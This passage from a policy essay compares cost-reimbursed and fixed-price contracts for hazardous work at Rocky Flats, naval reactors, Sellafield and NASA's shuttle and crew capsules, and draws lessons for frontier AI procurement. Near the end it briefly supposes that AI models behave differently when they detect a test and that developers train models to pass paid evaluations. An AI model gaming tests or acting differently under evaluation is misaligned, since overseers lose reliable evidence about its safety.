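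He raised the total but left the ten separate scores unchanged, so nobody could tell how much of the final rating reflected safety, and the 51 per cent rule no longer had any effect. Headquarters reviewed the award, as the new rules required. The weapons office, which needed the plant to resume production, agreed to the higher rating. The safety office objected but had only an advisory role.

One three-month rating is weak evidence about the rest of the department, which may have been stricter with Rockwell elsewhere. At its energy research centre in Santa Susana, California, the company regularly received "excellent" or "very good" ratings before 1991 and lower ones afterwards, and its manager told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the department had become "a bit more critical".

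### The reforms of the 1990s

In May 1993 the Secretary of Energy told Congress that the department was not in control of its contractors. A reform team reported the following February that fees did not properly reflect the quality of the work, that the department had few controls over costs, and that it was reimbursing some costs the government should not pay. The team wanted contracts with clear goals, payments tied to results, and competition at least every second term.

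By late 1996 the department had acted on 47 of the 48 recommendations, on average 11 months late. GAO judged that nine of these actions fell short of what the team had asked for. Most of the 47 actions were new policies and guidance, which would take years to affect the contracts.

The clearest disappointment was the lack of competition. Between July 1994 and August 1996 the department made 24 decisions about who would run its sites, and in 16 of them it kept the existing contractor without a competition. Those contracts were 35 years old on average. In three cases the department announced the extension before negotiating the new terms, and so lost much of its bargaining power.

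The department also tried to make contractors more careful by having them bear some of the financial risk. Its contracts with the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and two other laboratories, show that it got little for its money. Earlier contracts had required the university's agreement to most changes in policy or procedure, and the university had left known faults uncorrected for years. At one point the Lawrence Livermore laboratory could not account for about $45 million of government property. In 1992 the university accepted some financial risk, and its annual compensation rose from $13 million to about $30 million. The department admitted that similar deals with profit-making companies had been costly and had not made them more accountable. According to GAO, the risks were still too small to change how the companies behaved.

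### Two contracts that rewarded savings

The reformers also wanted contractors to share in any savings. GAO examined the first two contracts that used such incentives. One was for demolishing a powerhouse under the Oak Ridge contract in Tennessee. The other was for running the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, and its incentive had two parts with different formulas.

| | Oak Ridge demolition | Waste plant, fixed-price incentive part | Waste plant, award-fee part |
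|---|---|---|---|
| Target cost | $18.7m–$19.7m | $41.0m | $28.6m |
| Actual cost | $14.8m (expected) | $39.2m | $21.5m |
| Contractor's share of savings | 40%, up to $654,500 | 40% | 40%, up to the unearned award fee |
| Payment for savings | $654,500 | $732,906 | $1,294,878 |

At Oak Ridge the contractor estimated, without asking for bids, that a subcontractor would charge $10.9 million for part of the demolition. An independent engineering firm told the department that the work should cost $4.9 million. The department's project manager thought that was too low, and the department and the contractor settled on $10 million. After they signed, the contractor invited bids, and the winning bid was about $3.5 million.

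The contractor therefore earned the whole incentive just by finding a cheap subcontractor. If the subcontractor finished at its bid price, the rest of the job cost roughly $1.6 million to $2.6 million more than planned. If the target had included the engineering firm's estimate, it would have been between $13.6 million and $14.6 million, and the contractor would have earned no incentive. Ramey had worried about this problem 30 years earlier. Oak Ridge later limited how much a contractor could earn from cheap subcontracts, which GAO considered only a partial solution.

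At the waste plant, the contracting officer made the contractor certify that its cost data were accurate and complete, although the department's rules did not require it. She and the contractor both believed that the incentive had improved performance, but they had an interest in thinking so, and GAO did not investigate why costs fell. The target was at least more credible than the one at Oak Ridge.

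Under the award-fee part of that contract, however, cost savings could make up for poor performance. The contractor received only $620,622 of a possible $1,915,500 for performance, less than a third. But the contract also paid it 40 per cent of its savings, up to the amount of award fee it had failed to earn. It saved $7.1 million, so its share was more than enough to replace the lost fee, and it received the same total as a contractor with a perfect rating. It would have received that total even with a performance award of zero. An AI agency that used the same formula could cut an evaluator's fee for a careless search and then restore it because the search was cheap.

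### Was the contract to blame?

GAO's *Energy Management* (1992) concluded that the department's approach to contracting was "partially responsible" for serious environmental, safety and operational problems at its nuclear plants. That approach combined reimbursement with little oversight. GAO did not estimate how much each contributed, and the plants' history can't separate their effects because the plants had both. The history does show that once the government added production bonuses and stopped watching closely, reimbursement did not protect safety the way Ramey expected it to.

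The pressure to produce came from the buyer, the Department. Its officials admitted that production had taken priority over safety, and before 1985 nobody in its management had comprehensive responsibility for safety and the environment. Rezendes cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences finding that staff were used to putting production first. Civil servants running Rocky Flats under the same orders would have faced much the same pressure, though without a multimillion-dollar bonus for putting production first. The award fee probably made the pressure worse but did not create it.

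Underfunding was another cause. The grand jury alleged that regional officials told Rockwell to obey environmental law but did not budget for the measures Rockwell had told them it needed. Much of the plant dated from the 1950s. One of its newer buildings was so poorly designed that it did not work, so Rockwell kept processing plutonium in older buildings where workers could receive more radiation. A contractor whose costs are reimbursed has no reason to refuse to fix such problems, but it will rarely pay to fix them itself. The buyer's budget therefore limits safety, however conscientious the contractor is.

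Secrecy also kept out people who might have noticed the problems. The Environmental Protection Agency could not fine another federal department, and the department in charge of the plants could turn the agency's inspectors away. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the first independent body with a legal right to inspect these plants for nuclear safety, had no members until 1989. A classified project to train a frontier model could have the same weakness under any form of contract. Most current AI testing is different, because the developer is a private company and outsiders can often use the finished model.

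The Departments of Energy and Defense both hired contractors to run plants that handled hazardous waste, but Defense generally made its contractors pay their own environmental penalties, while Energy reimbursed them. If protection from fines had been the main cause of the violations, Energy's contractors should have broken the rules more often. GAO (1989) found that between 1983 and 1989 inspectors charged violations in about a third of inspections at both departments' plants, and that the violations were nearly identical.

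This is weak evidence that reimbursing fines did little harm. The fines were small and rare, so paying them may not have worried the Defense contractors much. The refusals at Rocky Flats could also have made Energy's record look better than it was, because inspectors can count only what they are allowed to see. The comparison cannot test reimbursement as a whole, because many of the Defense plants also had cost-reimbursement contracts.

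For its first 15 months at Rocky Flats, EG&G worked for a fixed fee, so it had no production bonus to earn, and the plant's plutonium operations were shut down for most of that time. The grand jury alleged that violations continued anyway. Many of the alleged violations involved waste that had built up over 40 years and had no legal place to go, so changing EG&G's fee could not have fixed them.

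## Where has cost-reimbursed hazardous work gone better, and what was different?

Kaiser-Hill, a joint venture of two engineering companies, removed the waste from Rocky Flats and demolished the plant under another cost-reimbursement contract. It took over from EG&G in 1995 and declared the cleanup finished in October 2005, more than a year early. The US Navy has reimbursed contractors for reactor work for more than seventy years and says it has never had a reactor accident. Britain also reimbursed a private consortium's costs for running Sellafield, its largest nuclear site, but ended that contract early after years of delays. All three buyers paid the contractor's costs, so reimbursement alone can't explain why the results differed so much.

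### Paying for the wrong results

Before 1995 the Department of Energy expected the Rocky Flats cleanup to take about 70 years and cost $36 billion. Its first contract with Kaiser-Hill tied 85 per cent of the fee to specific results. *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006), an account by the department's own site managers, reports more than 60 of these targets at a time. Kaiser-Hill had promised a fifth of its fee to its employees, who took the targets seriously. When the department offered a fee for recycling cafeteria waste, the company posted monitors beside the bins. When it offered one for removing some old trailers, the company moved them to a storage lot next door.

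The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found more expensive mistakes. Its *Audit of the Contractor Incentive Programs* (1997) describes two fees that Kaiser-Hill earned for venting drums that might contain explosive gas. The first was $339,774 for venting 1,204 drums in three months, and the second was $666,353 for venting about 600 in the next three.

The safety targets were no better. Kaiser-Hill could earn a $584,240 fee for finding its own safety violations, as long as the department found no more than two. The department found three and paid the fee anyway. It also paid $60,920 under a target to cut violations by 10 per cent in a building that had had none the previous quarter.

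Local officials defended some of the payments, including $1.7 million for keeping buildings available for work, whether or not any work was done in them. The auditors objected to this payment, but the officials replied that the buildings had gone from being usable 20 to 30 per cent of the time to 80 to 90 per cent. By 1999 the department had cut the list to fewer than 15 targets and replaced the bonuses for safety with penalties.

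### The closure contract

In January 2000 the department and Kaiser-Hill signed a new contract for the whole job. *The Rocky Flats Closure Contract* (Dan and Sandlin, 2001) sets out its terms. Dan managed the contract for the department and Sandlin managed it for Kaiser-Hill, so both had an interest in praising it.

Kaiser-Hill's contract set a target cost of $3.963 billion and a target fee of $340 million. The fee rose by 30 cents for each dollar the company saved below the target cost and fell by 30 cents for each dollar it spent above $4.163 billion. The fee did not change if the final cost fell between those two amounts.

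| Final cost | Fee, before any deductions for safety or lateness |
|---|---|
| $3.563bn or less | $460m |
| $3.763bn | $400m |
| $3.963bn to $4.163bn | $340m |
| $4.463bn | $250m |
| About $4.8bn or more | $150m |

A very late finish could cost Kaiser-Hill another $20 million, so the lowest possible fee was $130 million before any safety deductions. The department planned to hold back about half of the target fee during the work and release much of that money once the company had finished the most dangerous parts.

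The contract set seven physical conditions for completion. For example, the buildings had to be gone, at least three feet of fill had to cover the foundations, and water leaving the site in two creeks had to meet Colorado's standards. When Kaiser-Hill declared the work complete, the department had 90 days to list any defects, which the company had to fix at its own expense.

The department also had to supply shipping containers and find sites that would accept the waste. If it was late, Kaiser-Hill could ask for more money or time. In return, the company gave up the right to ask for more when it found contamination in unexpected places, as long as the total amount of waste stayed within the estimates.

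The department could also cut the fee for safety failures, in three categories:

- For the worst events, such as a death the contractor had caused, it could take six months' worth of fee.
- For conditions that seriously harmed safety, it could take up to $2 million.
- For signs that the company was not paying enough attention to safety, it could take up to $250,000.

Most of these deductions were small next to what the company could gain by cutting costs. With a 30 per cent share of any savings, Kaiser-Hill would have earned an extra $3 million in fee by skipping a $10 million safety measure. A $2 million deduction could not have deterred that, even if the department was certain to notice the omission.

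A stoppage could cost the company much more. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (2001) estimated that a two-year delay would add about $530 million to the project's cost, or roughly $22 million a month. Kaiser-Hill's 30 per cent share would have been about $6.6 million a month, while a contractor on a fixed fee would have lost none of that. Cost sharing therefore gave Kaiser-Hill a strong reason to avoid accidents that would stop the whole project, but also a reason to hide problems that might lead to a stoppage.

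### How the department responded to safety problems

The new contract started badly. Kaiser-Hill reported 49 violations of safety requirements in fiscal year 2000, up from 27 the year before. Most were procedural, but some could have caused serious injuries. Unsafe work practices closed one waste storage building for three months. In July and November 2000 the department cut the company's fee by a total of $410,000.

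In January 2001 the head of the Department of Energy's Rocky Flats office wrote to Kaiser-Hill's president that management was inadequate to ensure safety "at every level and in each project". Within days the two sent a joint letter to every worker on the site. The field office also asked another part of the department for an outside safety review, which took place that February and March.

The Department of Energy's enforcement office investigated separately in April, and the department issued its *Preliminary Notice of Violation issued to Kaiser-Hill Company, LLC* (2001) in July. The department considered most of the individual events fairly minor but worried that they kept happening and that supervisors had taken part in several of them. In the 1980s, officials had seen similar repetition at Rocky Flats and still given Rockwell high scores.

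Incidents continued in 2003. In March a reversed airflow spread radioactive material through several rooms, and in May a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. The department proposed a $522,500 penalty for these and other violations, according to EHS Today's *DOE Cites Kaiser-Hill Co. for Nuclear Safety Rule Violations* (2004).

Over the whole project, injuries fell sharply. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) gives these rates per 100 full-time workers:

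| | Rocky Flats, July 1995 | Rocky Flats, end of 2004 | US construction industry, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | 7.6 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Cases with lost workdays | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The department's managers say nobody died or was seriously injured in the cleanup. Low injury rates do not prove that the nuclear work was safe, since a ventilation failure can contaminate a building without hurting anyone. The contract also set limits on both injury rates, which may have discouraged some workers from reporting injuries.

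### How much credit does the contract deserve?

In December 2000 Kaiser-Hill gave itself only a 15 per cent chance of finishing by December 2006. It finished 14 months before that date and earned $510 million, about $50 million more than the original maximum of $460 million. The maximum was changed in 2003, when the company was confident of earning the full amount and officials saw that it had stopped pushing to save time or money. They raised the maximum by $100 million and ended up paying $49 million more for a further $129 million in savings. This was a good deal for the department, but it also shows how an incentive stops working once the contractor reaches the top of the range.

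GAO lists the incentive as only one of four reasons for the early finish. The others were better solutions to technical problems, a faster process for approving the work, and a favourable site. Contamination spread slowly in the dry climate, and thick layers of shale and claystone kept it out of the deep aquifer. Congress also provided steady funding and settled the land's future use by making it a wildlife refuge. GAO warns that incentive fees often fail elsewhere. About half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts it had reviewed at the Department of Defense missed their target price or were likely to.

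The buyer had also changed. About 190 federal employees oversaw the contractor in 2000, more than three times as many as in the mid-1980s. Department staff could look up the company's schedule and cost data from their desks, and every quarter they physically checked the work it reported as complete. Len Ackland, who wrote a history of the plant, said in Government Executive's *Rocky Flats nuclear cleanup effort finally on track* (2002) that environmental specialists, rather than "bomb-builders posing as environmental specialists", were in charge on both sides for the first time.

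The Environmental Protection Agency and Colorado, whose inspectors the department had once turned away, now kept staff on the site and could require changes during the work.

Even so, the department never independently assessed the quality of the soil data that Kaiser-Hill collected, although it had agreed to, and it did not finish a planned review of the company's radiation scans. GAO considered the company's own controls sound, but the department had no way to be sure they were working.

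### The Navy's reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, run jointly by the Navy and the Department of Energy, designs and looks after the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Westinghouse and General Electric ran its two main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, for decades, and a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor runs them now. The government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a mostly fixed fee.

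The programme's headquarters has always treated its contractors very differently from how the Atomic Energy Commission treated most of its own. When a laboratory proposes a design or a change, government engineers at headquarters question it, ask for more analysis and decide whether to approve it. To do this, they have to understand the reactor about as well as its designers do.

The programme also stations its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. They watch the work every day and report to headquarters, not to site managers. A manager who wants to meet a delivery date therefore can't easily keep bad news from headquarters.

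Admiral Hyman Rickover led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He picked its engineers himself and expected regular written reports on problems. When he left, an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors eight-year terms and responsibility for the reactors from design to disposal. A director who approves a risky shortcut is therefore likely to still be in office when it causes trouble, and cannot blame another agency. At Rocky Flats in the 1980s, by contrast, the officials responsible for production had more power than those responsible for safety.

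The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. The figure is the Navy's own, and the programme is largely secret. But GAO, which was very critical of the weapons plants, told Congress in 1991 it had found no significant deficiencies in safety and environmental practices at the naval reactor sites it reviewed.

Concentrating so much authority in one person had drawbacks. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting more than $60,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for him. Few people could have challenged him while he was in charge, and a less capable director with the same powers could have done a lot of damage.

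### Sellafield under private management

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's first nuclear weapons and later reprocessed spent fuel. Some of its old ponds and silos hold decades of badly recorded waste, and their builders made little provision for removing it. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the site.

In 2008 the authority brought in Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of URS (American), AMEC (British) and Areva (French). The consortium took over the shares of Sellafield Ltd, which employed the workforce and held the nuclear licence, and supplied the company's senior managers. The authority reimbursed Sellafield Ltd's allowable costs and paid a performance fee, which went to the consortium as profit. The arrangement could last up to 17 years, with opportunities to end it earlier.

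Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that earlier plans for Sellafield had been unrealistic and that major projects were running late and over budget. Taxpayers bore almost all of the risk. In 2013, a parliamentary committee pointed out that the consortium had received £54 million in fees for 2011–12, when only two of 14 major projects were on track. That same year, a court fined Sellafield Ltd £700,000 for sending radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill.

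The authority extended the contract anyway in late 2013. The auditors' next report described further delays and cost increases, and in January 2015 the government announced that the arrangement would end. The authority became the direct owner of Sellafield Ltd in April 2016.

The official reason was that the model did not suit the site. A private owner can take on financial risk when both sides know roughly what the job involves, as they did at some simpler British sites. Nobody knew exactly what was in Sellafield's worst buildings or how to empty them, so the authority could not agree a firm price and kept most of the risk itself, even though it was paying for private ownership.

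Sellafield's work was still cost-reimbursed after the company returned to public ownership, with the public paying the costs. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that progress had improved, although major projects were still late and over budget. The improvement is weak evidence for public ownership, because some of it came from work started under the consortium.

### Comparing the three

| | Rocky Flats closure | Naval reactors | Sellafield, 2008–2016 |
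|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Seven physical conditions, due within seven years | None, since the work continues as long as the fleet does | About a century away, and uncertain |
| Buyer's expertise | Environmental specialists and about 190 federal staff | Engineers who approve the contractor's designs | A small authority that relied heavily on the operator's plans |
| Fee at risk | $330m at first, later $430m | Very little | Performance fees, £54m of them paid for 2011–12 |
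| Power to stop work | Held by the department and used | Held by the programme's director | Held by an independent regulator, but stopping left old waste where it was |

The results do not match how much of the fee was at risk. The naval programme put almost none at risk and has the best safety record, while Sellafield's consortium had a substantial performance fee and disappointed its buyer. A definite end state helped at Rocky Flats because it let the department pay for a result, but the Navy did well without one. The results best match how well the buyer could understand and challenge the work.

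The power to stop work was also less useful at Sellafield than at the other two, because a regulator who halts the emptying of a leaking pond leaves the waste in it, whereas halting a submarine reactor makes the reactor less dangerous.

Three cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are well-known examples, not a random sample, and they differ in country, period, technology and much else. Sellafield was probably the hardest of the three jobs, so the contracts and staff from the other two might have done badly there too. Success is also measured differently, since the evidence from Sellafield is mostly about cost and delay, not injuries. All three buyers reimbursed costs, so the comparison can't show whether a fixed price would have been safer. It does show that reimbursement is compatible with close oversight and a good safety record.

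### Which conditions does frontier AI work meet?

Some AI safety work has a clear end. An agency can ask an evaluator to run a fixed set of tests on a particular version of a model and deliver the logs by a certain date, then check that the evaluator did so. Making a model safe is much harder to define, because the model may behave differently when users give it new tools or when it detects a test.

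Rocky Flats had a milder version of this problem, because the department and regulators had to decide what counted as clean. They originally set the level of plutonium that would trigger a cleanup at 651 picocuries per gram of soil. After local groups objected and paid experts studied the question, they lowered it to 50 for the top three feet. The new level corresponded to about one extra cancer for every 500,000 people exposed. They could then take soil samples to see whether Kaiser-Hill had met the standard. AI evaluators have no accepted way to convert test results into a similar estimate of harm. A developer paid a large fee for passing a particular test might train the model to pass it, much as Kaiser-Hill moved the trailers next door.

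The US government has some expertise in frontier AI, but CAISI's $10 million budget does not pay for anything like the Navy's engineering staff. CAISI's staff mostly test models that developers give them, and do not approve the design or training as naval engineers do. The Navy also had decades to learn about a fairly small number of reactor types, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

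The government has the least power to stop work when a private company pays for its own model, because agencies cannot block the model's release. An agency that hires an evaluator can halt the evaluation but not the model. If the government paid for the training, it could insist on the right to stop it and have its own engineers on site to judge when to do so. With Kaiser-Hill's 30 per cent share of extra costs, the developer would lose $6 million if a month's stoppage added $20 million to the bill, so the engineers could not rely on the developer to tell them when something looked wrong.

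## Did fixed prices and hands-off buying make spaceflight safer?

NASA lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts while reimbursing the shuttle's main contractors for their costs. In 2014 it ordered two new crew capsules at fixed prices and left far more of the engineering to the companies that built them. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried astronauts safely since 2020. Boeing's Starliner lost some of its steering on its only crewed flight, in June 2024, and returned without its crew. Both companies had the same form of contract, so a fixed price can't explain their different results. Investigators mostly blamed the three failures on engineering, schedules and management, although they also thought NASA had set up or supervised its contracts badly.

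### The contract for Challenger's boosters

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid rocket motors, which supplied about 80 per cent of the thrust at lift-off. It shipped each motor in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site, sealing the joints with rubber O-rings. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand motor. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

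Thiokol had a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) describes the terms for a batch of 23 pairs of motors, which included the pair on Challenger.

| Event | Effect on Thiokol's fee |
|---|---|
| Each dollar spent below the target cost | Up 60 cents |
| Each dollar spent above the target cost | Down by up to 40 cents |
| All the motors perform successfully | Up 12.5 per cent |
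| A faulty motor destroys a shuttle or kills its crew | Down $10 million |
| A seal leaks without causing a disaster | None |

Thiokol would lose $10 million if one of its motors destroyed a shuttle. It could earn the same amount by spending $16.7 million less than planned, provided its total fee did not exceed 15 per cent of the contract's cost. If it put the chance of destroying a shuttle at one in 100 per launch, the penalty would average $100,000 a launch. NASA could impose the penalty only if it could show that the joint did not meet the contract's specification.

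Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings more than 25 times before the Challenger accident. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Awarded Thiokol Bonus of $75 Million* (1986) quotes a congressional report complaining that Thiokol could still collect a near-maximum incentive fee of about $75 million. The report overlooked a $10 million penalty when it said the contract contained no performance penalties, but it was right that the leaks cost Thiokol nothing.

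GAO's figures for the 23 pairs are smaller. Thiokol earned $47.8 million in fees before the accident, including $9.3 million in incentive fees. NASA paid $6.9 million of the incentive fees for projected savings, nearly three times the $2.4 million it paid for seven pairs of motors that had flown successfully. NASA's contracting officer later concluded that Thiokol had overstated its original price by about $2.2 million, which inflated the savings, and tried to take back $1.05 million of the fee.

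However, the fee formula did not stop Thiokol from working on a fix for the joint. Before the accident, NASA was already reimbursing the company for a redesign and paying it a fee for the work. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA had kept flying the flawed design while it followed a 27-month repair programme, and that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet.

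### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the contract, challenged the advice in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still objected, and that they would very probably have called off the launch if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer".

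Thiokol had good reason to please NASA. Analysts put its revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, and it was negotiating its next contract, to supply motors for 60 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. A month earlier, NASA had announced that it would open part of the following contract to competition for the first time. NASA's lawyers later worried that Thiokol might claim to have recommended the launch under economic duress. A fixed price on the current contract would not have removed this pressure, which came from the hope of future work.

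The House committee gave less weight to that night. It thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had plenty of information about the leaks but did not act on it. They had put flight schedules and cost-cutting ahead of safety. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the committee admitted that Congress and the administration had encouraged that goal. It also criticised NASA's contract incentives, which mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets and did too little for safety and quality.

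*The Challenger Accident*, part of a history of the Marshall centre, gives a more sympathetic account. Marshall's engineers and managers had studied the joints, concluded that they were not hazardous and told their superiors so. If they believed this, a larger penalty would have made little difference, because they would not have expected to incur it.

### What Thiokol lost

After the accident, NASA considered taking the $10 million and making Thiokol redesign the joint without a fee and replace the lost hardware, possibly including the shuttle itself. NASA's lawyers thought they could show that the joint had not worked at every temperature the specification required. But Thiokol could argue that the specification was ambiguous, that NASA had accepted the design, or that NASA had launched outside the permitted temperatures. NASA decided to settle rather than risk a long court case that might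 disrupt the space programme.

Under the 1987 settlement, Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million of its fee, and NASA agreed not to formally find the company responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Waive Profit on Shuttle Booster Repairs* reported that NASA then said it had no need to consider the penalty further. Thiokol did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work without a fee, but NASA reimbursed its costs.

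Thiokol's maximum fee on the contract rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the $10 million reduction. But the amount of work more than doubled, so the maximum fee fell from about 14 per cent of the estimated cost to about 6 per cent. Thiokol therefore made less profit per dollar of work, but did not have to pay for the failure itself.

NASA also replaced the incentive fee with an award fee for the remaining work. It based half of the award on specific events, such as a design review or the delivery of a pair of motors, and half on broader judgements of performance, including quality and reliability. The contracting officer wanted to be able to shift the emphasis when a problem appeared. But if Thiokol failed to earn part of the award in one period, NASA could carry half of the unearned money forward and pay it later, which today's federal rules do not allow.

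### Columbia and the contractor that ran the shuttle

By the mid-1990s NASA was short of money. In 1995 a review team led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, advised that the shuttle was mature enough for a private company to run with less government supervision. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's routine operation to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Rockwell and Lockheed Martin, without competitive bidding.

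Under the Space Flight Operations Contract, worth about $7 billion over six years, NASA reimbursed United Space Alliance's costs and paid it fees. The company had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn a performance fee. It kept 35 per cent of any savings, and NASA kept the rest. NASA badly needed its share, so it had reason to welcome savings without checking closely where they came from.

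NASA changed its role from "oversight" to "insight", which meant relying more on the contractor's data and less on its own checks. Its shuttle staff fell from about 3,000 in 1995 to about 1,800 by the end of the decade. NASA also reduced the number of tasks that government inspectors had to check at the launch site from tens of thousands to about 8,500. Some of these cuts began before the contract, so the contract was not their only cause.

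The launch site also changed how it recorded some failures. From 2001 it divided stray objects left in the shuttle, such as tools or scraps of tape, into two categories, one much more lenient than the usual aerospace standard. Managers at Los Alamos who pressed staff to grade problems as less serious had a similar effect on the records there.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The foam had broken a hole in the wing's heat-resistant edge. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

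The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They were also trying to meet a February 2004 launch date for a section of the International Space Station. The board rejected Kraft's view of the shuttle as a mature vehicle, and thought that staff cuts and outsourcing had left NASA without much of the hands-on knowledge it needed to oversee safety. In 1986, the House committee had similarly doubted that NASA had enough technical experts to run the shuttle properly.

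The 35 per cent share of savings is hard to blame, because Lockheed Martin built the tank under a separate contract and NASA's own managers refused the pictures. The operations contract probably had an indirect effect. Engineers from United Space Alliance and its subcontractor Boeing did much of the analysis of the damage, and NASA's managers accepted a reassuring summary without questioning its weak points. A manager who knew the wing better might have asked how far the contractor's computer model had gone beyond its test data.

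### Two capsules at fixed prices

After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. Its Commercial Crew Program helped American companies develop capsules that they would own and NASA would pay to use. Like the shuttle managers, the programme's officials expected to save money by doing less of the work themselves.

| | Boeing Starliner | SpaceX Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
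| Fixed price in 2014 | $4.2bn | $2.6bn |
| NASA certification for crews | Not yet | 2020 |
| Crewed flights by February 2026 | 1 | 13 for NASA, 7 private |
| Deaths | None | None |

The flight counts come from Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

A coding error cut short Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, stuck valves delayed the repeat flight in 2021, and three thrusters failed during that flight in 2022. Boeing paid for the repeat flight, setting aside $410 million. The company has absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs on Starliner, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Under cost reimbursement, taxpayers would have paid most of that.

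Repeating the uncrewed flight was also a safety measure, since Boeing could have asked to go straight to a crewed one. In this case, at least, a contractor on a fixed price paid for another test. A loss as large as Boeing's could make a company reluctant to pay for tests that nobody insists on, as the theory of cost-cutting predicts, but NASA's investigators did not name the fixed price as a cause of Starliner's problems.

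NASA still paid for some of Starliner's problems. The NASA Office of Inspector General's June 2026 report, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, says that NASA spent an extra $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights in place of Starliner's. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised flights that might never take place. In November 2025, NASA and Boeing had cut the number of guaranteed operational flights from six to four, with the first carrying only cargo.

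### What NASA could see of Starliner

As Starliner approached the space station in June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board, five of its thrusters failed. It could no longer move forward, and the crew had less control over where it pointed. Controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and Starliner docked. On the uncrewed return in September, another thruster failed. Losing its one remaining backup would have killed any crew on board, according to NASA's investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. Wilmore and Williams stayed in orbit for 286 days and came home in a Crew Dragon.

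NASA set up an independent team to investigate in February 2025. The team interviewed 66 people about how the agency had made its decisions, and named three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the programme left it without enough data to judge the spacecraft.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them.
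- NASA's programme wanted two successful companies so much that it accepted greater risks.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) adds that Boeing had relied on subcontractors without supervising them closely enough.

NASA's early development deals with the companies were Space Act agreements, its version of the other transaction agreements that the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to AI companies. Under these agreements, according to the investigators' report quoted in Robert Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, NASA's staff "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" and could not require Boeing to resolve any comments they did submit. An engineer who saw from a drawing that a thruster could overheat might have had no formal way to make Boeing address it.

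NASA later had limited contractual rights to data from Boeing's flight simulator, but the inspector general found that it never used them and so never fully analysed failures in the simulations. The auditors thought NASA had been overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had flown before. They also warned that NASA now has too few staff for proper oversight, so stronger data rights may not help much.

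NASA also knew about the thruster problem before the crewed flight. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown the risk of overheating, and thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights, but NASA accepted the risk. According to Aerospace America, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said earlier investigations had often stopped before finding the real cause.

Some staff felt they had to prove that Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove that it was safe. One told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Because the launch date kept slipping, the programme spent 41 months of a five-year period within six months of a planned launch. Engineers had little chance to step away from preparing for the next flight and rethink the thrusters.

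NASA at first let the programme investigate itself, according to Wattles's *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (2026). It took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, the category for its most serious accidents. When NASA released the report in February 2026, it blacked out many technical details at Boeing's direction. Outsiders therefore know more about shouting in meetings than about why the thrusters failed, and NASA itself was still looking for the technical cause. By late September the agency was planning another flight, but no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

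### Why did Crew Dragon do better?

Zimmerman argues that NASA's investigators drew the wrong lesson. He blames Boeing, because SpaceX had similar freedom and produced a capsule that works. He thinks NASA should stop buying from companies that fail rather than go back to supervising every detail.

He is right that light supervision doesn't always produce a bad spacecraft. But NASA may not have supervised the two companies equally. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, suggested in 2020 that NASA had watched SpaceX more closely because its methods were unfamiliar, and perhaps had not watched Boeing closely enough. This fits the inspector general's finding of overconfidence. SpaceX had also been flying cargo to the space station in an earlier Dragon since 2012, so it could find faults in orbit without risking lives.

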